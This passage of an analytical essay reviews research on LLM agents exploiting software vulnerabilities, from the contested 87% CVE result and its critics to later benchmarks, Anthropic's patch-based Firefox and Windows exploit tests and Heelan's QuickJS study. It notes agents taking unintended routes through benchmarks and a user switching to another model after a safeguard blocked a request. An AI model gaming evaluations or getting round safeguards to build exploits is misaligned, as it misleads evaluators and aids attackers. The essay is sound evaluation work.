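Rohlf replied that release would endanger no one. In his February review, he wrote that the attacks were not new, that security researchers value open discussion because it helps them build defences, and that the prompts and test websites would have given readers much-needed context. He is clearly right about the websites, because the group had built them and no member of the public was using them. The prompts are a closer call, since a good one might save an attacker some work. But Fang and colleagues had already described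 the agent's design and the gist of its prompt, and had stressed how simple the agent was to build. If it was that simple, withholding the prompt gave little protection. OpenAI's request also covered only the prompts, so it did not justify leaving out the scanner settings, the success rate for each flaw or the pages that the agent opened.

The researchers did not publish the April prompt, though others could request it, so readers could not judge how much of the 87% was due to it. The researchers faced a similar problem with an evaluation by Mary Phuong and colleagues, which reported much weaker hacking performance than theirs. They wrote that the difference was hard to understand because the details of that agent were not public, and their best guess was that the prompt largely explained the gap. Their own February tests also suggest that prompts matter, since GPT-4 exploited none of the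 hard flaws when they gave it a less detailed prompt.

The April paper was nonetheless more open than the February one. Happe and Cito class its test set as documented because the CVE numbers allow others to rebuild it, whereas the February paper gave only broad categories of flaw. In 2025 Kang, with Zhu and colleagues, published a stricter standard, a checklist that calls for open data and evaluation code, measures of statistical significance and appropriate baselines. The April paper falls short on all three. None of the ten established benchmarks that they assessed met every one of their reporting criteria either.

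Shanchieh Yang, director of research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's Global Cybersecurity Institute, independently reached a similar verdict. In a September interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, he called the 87% an overstatement and said that as a reviewer he would reject the claim because "there is too much generalization". He said results would depend on the type of target, such as a web service, print server or router, and on how many times the researchers had tried. He also wanted them to share their experiments and code. His point about targets repeats the selection objection and is sound, but his point about tries is weaker because the paper reports both the five attempts and the 40% rate.

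Yang wondered whether the agent had really worked without human intervention, since he thought of language models as co-pilots that need instructions and feedback. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone helped during the runs. Yang also told Gregory that even the best models would refuse such work unless the user broke their safeguards, but Fang and colleagues had reported in February that OpenAI's service did not block the agent's attacks. Yang did not raise Rohlf's main objection, that the agent could look up public exploits. He was more sceptical than Rohlf about what the technology could do with flaws unlike any seen before. He thought a language model could do little with them, because breaking into something new required human understanding, whereas Rohlf expected AI models to give defenders a significant advantage.

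## What later tests found, and Rohlf's wider conclusion

Kang and his co-authors do not appear to have replied to Rohlf directly, but their later work addressed some of his criticisms. In their next study, they prevented the agents from looking up the flaws, and in 2025 they published a larger benchmark with a less selective sample.

### The Illinois group's later studies

The agent in the April 2024 paper had difficulty switching from one line of attack to another, which mattered most when it had no CVE description. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the website and decides what to attack. A manager agent then chooses among six specialists, most built for one kind of attack, and passes on information from earlier runs. All four of the April paper's authors took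 part in the study, which Zhu and colleagues presented at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

They tested the system with GPT-4 on 14 web vulnerabilities, without giving it the descriptions. All 14 already had CVE entries, so they were zero-days only in the sense that the agents weren't told about them. Four came from the April sample. The team of agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities (presumably six of the 14) in at least one of five attempts, and 18% of individual attempts succeeded. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions exploited half as many vulnerabilities.

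The researchers wrote that they "manually ensured that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities", but did not explain how. They also gave each specialist five or six web documents chosen "for the specific vulnerability at hand". That phrase probably refers to the type of flaw, since most of the specialists handled one type each. If it refers to the individual flaw, the documents could have included an exploit. Removing the documents cut the success rate per attempt by more than half.

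If the documents were general, the study is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could devise some simple web attacks without copying them. One run the researchers describe also supports this. An agent planted a script in a part of the website that the CVE did not mention, and found the recorded flaw only on its next run. An agent following a published exploit would probably have gone straight to that flaw.

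The study may include the test that was missing in April, in which the agent has the description but cannot search. For comparison, the researchers ran the April agent with descriptions, and it exploited about 1.8 times as many flaws as the agent team, or roughly 11 of the 14, which is close to the original 87%. But they mention the ban on searching only when they describe the specialists, so it is unclear whether it also applied to this agent.

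The group's next study produced much lower scores. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) started from all CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those in free, open-source web applications with a severity score of at least 9.0. They dropped those they could not reproduce, leaving 40. Setting up and exploiting each one took them 5 to 24 hours of work. The group had previously judged success by hand, but now used a program to check whether an agent had achieved one of eight damaging outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator.

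On CVE-Bench, the best agents exploited five of the 40 flaws (13%) when given the CVE description and five attempts. An agent designed for capture-the-flag exercises exploited one. Without the description, the best score was 10%, or four flaws, according to a table of published results in *CyberEvolver* (2026), so the description raised the best score by one flaw. In Fang and colleagues' April 2024 study, the description had raised the score by 12 flaws out of 15, and they had concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. On CVE-Bench, the agents mostly failed even when they knew what the vulnerability was.

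The sample probably accounts for part of the fall from 87% to 13%, but the agents and the scoring also changed. Web access may have changed too. The rules barred the agents from attacking other systems or brute-forcing passwords, but the paper's description of them does not mention web search.

Kang (2025), in a talk also titled *CVE-Bench*, came close to conceding Rohlf's objection about the sample. He said he was "picking on my own lab" and used the team-of-agents study as his example of a result that might not be representative. (He gave its score as 60% of 15 flaws, but the paper reports 42% of 14.) He contrasted it with the 10% on CVE-Bench, for which he said his group had taken every suitable CVE from a fixed period to avoid sampling bias. The benchmark still over-represents flaws that are easy to rebuild, since by his account about half of the candidates were lost at the rebuilding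 stage. He did not mention Rohlf or web search.

Scores on the benchmark have since risen sharply. *CyberEvolver* lists a February 2026 result of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the first version of CVE-Bench. That run appears to have covered only 34 of the 40 tasks, but the model would still have scored about 77% if it had failed the other six. The first version also had scoring problems that its makers later corrected, although these presumably affected the 2025 results too. A more serious concern is that the vulnerabilities date from mid-2024, so a 2026 model may have seen exploits for them in its training data.

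### Exploits built from patches

Rohlf wanted a test that gave models a CVE description and no web search. Anthropic's June 2026 study seems to be the closest anyone has come to that, though its models received the patch itself. Xiao and colleagues took 18 recent security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code that websites send to a browser. Each model worked in a container with a terminal and a text editor but no internet access. It received the code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the developers' test for the bug and withheld the advisory and the original reporter's demonstration.

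The first task was to produce a proof of concept, here a file that crashed the old version but not the patched one. With three attempts per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for two. The next task was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file the JavaScript code should not have been able to reach. Mythos Preview did this for eight flaws, Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. The other two models produced no exploits. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

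Xiao and colleagues then tried 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public advisories. All 21 flaws became public after the models' training data ended. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each used 13 of the flaws to crash Windows, Opus 4.8 used 15, and Mythos Preview used 18. Only Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. It did so for eight flaws, at a total cost of $15,700. These exploits cost about $2,000 each, more than 200 times the $8.80 that Fang and colleagues had estimated for theirs, but the targets were much harder.

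These results are hard to explain by retrieval. The models could not search, and a grader checked that each exploit worked on the vulnerable version and, for Windows, that it used the assigned flaw.

A patch, however, shows exactly which lines changed, whereas a CVE description may not even name the faulty function. Real attackers usually have the patch too, so providing it makes the test a more realistic measure of the threat, but the results don't show how many of these flaws the models could have exploited from a description alone. The Firefox tests also used the JavaScript engine on its own. An attacker who takes over that engine in the full browser normally still has to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

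Anthropic tested its own models with their safeguards switched off. It has a commercial interest in showing that they are capable, but also an interest in their seeming safe, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, none of which they tested.

### A flaw with no public exploit

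*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a January 2026 experiment in which Sean Heelan asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his own agents had discovered the flaw, so there was no existing exploit to copy. The experiment did not depend on a company's account of its own models, and unlike Fang and colleagues, Heelan published his code and raw data.

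Heelan set six scenarios with different goals and different defences switched on. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file even though several layers of protection blocked the usual methods. It succeeded in just over three hours by chaining seven function calls. This cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the agents Heelan ran in parallel.

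He cautioned that the agents used known gaps in the protections rather than finding new general ways to break them, although he notes that human exploit developers mostly work this way too. He also cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Anthropic's later results support this second caveat, because Opus 4.5, which solved four of Heelan's six scenarios, built no working exploits for Firefox's engine.

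Independent tests of whether agents can find a flaw unaided have had more mixed results. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, described a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent called Strix ran for almost 12 hours without finding it. The test involved only one flaw, Strix was one of several tools Zhang tried, and finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting a known one.

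Rohlf's point about method has held up better than his doubts about capability. The security company ProjectDiscovery has repeatedly seen agents take unintended routes through its benchmarks, such as using public source code and stored secrets. PentesterLab (2026) also reported this.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Rohlf ended his April 2024 post with claims that went well beyond the paper. He wrote that LLMs' ability to automate laborious hacking work "certainly doesn't change anything" about the existing asymmetry between attacker and defender. He described the potential benefit to defenders as "orders of magnitude larger" than the benefit to attackers. He also warned that papers like this one could reinforce a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and must be controlled.

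Rohlf limited the last of these claims to "current state of the art models", meaning those of April 2024, so nothing Mythos Preview did in 2026 can refute it. The claim was reasonable given the evidence at the time, since the best public demonstration was an agent that exploited mostly simple web flaws and failed in 60% of its runs.

His claim about defenders has no such limit, because he wrote of LLMs in general. He gave no measurement to support "orders of magnitude". He supported the claim about asymmetry by arguing that good defence never relies on knowing which exploit or tool an attacker will use. This would apply to stronger models as well, and it is a good argument for measures such as isolating important systems from each other. It is a weaker argument about patching, because a defender who knows about a flaw can still be breached if they patch it too slowly.

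Rohlf (2024) developed the case in October in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that AI would help defenders more because attacks are cheap and defence is expensive. His reasoning seems to be that automation helps most where there is the most work to do. He now thought AI could shift the old asymmetry towards defenders, and that even partial adoption might make attacks too expensive for less sophisticated criminals such as ransomware gangs. But he called this "not a foregone conclusion", because defenders have to adopt the tools and use them properly, and he allowed that AI models might create more vulnerable software than they secure.

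The premise that attacks take little effort is only partly true. Running a known exploit takes little effort, but Xiao and colleagues describe writing one as the step most held back by a shortage of expertise. If so, attackers also had a labour shortage that AI could relieve. Heelan expects that a group's ability to break into networks will soon be limited by how much computation it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He is less sure about the work that follows a break-in, because an agent can practise an exploit offline any number of times, while one mistake inside a live network can get it thrown out.

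In February 2025, Rohlf argued in *The definition of cyber "defense"* that policy discussions tend to count only the staff who monitor running systems as defenders, and leave out the engineers who find and fix flaws before release. This is a fair correction, and it makes the defensive benefit look larger. He still thought that AI had "significantly more potential" for defence, a milder phrase than "orders of magnitude", and he warned that restrictions on AI tools could slow down security teams without stopping attackers. Rohlf's employer had a stake in that question. A CSIS podcast episode from June 2025, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, lists him as a security engineer at Meta, which develops AI models.

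He also revised his view of what models could do. In February 2025, Rohlf wrote on Bluesky that OpenAI's reasoning models were "a game changer" for analysing code. In August he wrote CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, which states that the best models could generate exploits for simple web vulnerabilities, often with minor human corrections. This is consistent with his position in April 2024, when he said only that the UIUC paper failed to prove that models could do this.

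In August 2025, Rohlf wrote that models could not generate exploits for complex memory flaws "in a zero-shot manner", which means in one go, without examples or repeated attempts. He added that a model might first need to run the program and observe it. Heelan's agents did that five months later, so their results did not contradict his literal claim. But Rohlf had expected LLMs mainly to help people build reusable parts of an exploit, and by January 2026 agents were producing complete exploits. Rohlf doesn't seem to have published a view on the 2026 results. A copy of his homepage saved that January lists nothing newer than November 2025.

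### The race between exploits and patches

The prediction in the Dailydave thread that exploits would outpace patching has held up better than the other objections. It appears under Koshy's name, but he was probably quoting a message missing from the archive, and he was sceptical of the AI of the time.

Xiao and colleagues report figures on how quickly exploits can be written and patches delivered. The Firefox fixes they studied had been public for a median of 19 days before users received them in a release, and Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in less than an hour. Windows Autopatch, one of Microsoft's faster update services, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

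In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described an even shorter gap (quoted in Willison, 2026). He had posted a fix for a flaw in an OCaml web library that let outsiders request files they should not see, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. Scanners constantly send such requests to websites, so the timing alone does not prove that someone was watching the project.

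Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. He found that his agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description. In 2024, GPT-4 had exploited one of 15 flaws without a CVE description, though it was attacking running systems and the paper does not indicate that it had their source code.

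The maintainer used DeepSeek to check his own software because a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable had blocked the request. Anyone who wanted to attack the software could also use DeepSeek, which was another capable model. Rohlf had warned about this situation in February 2025.

Good evidence also supports the defensive benefit he predicted. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, from May 2026, reports that Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the UK government were among those who praised it. But Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said that his project had received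 about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

Experts still disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026 that AI favours attackers for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) thought that established security practices could largely control the risk, which is close to Rohlf's position in 2024. Martin (2026) reported Chismon's warning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, but also noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.
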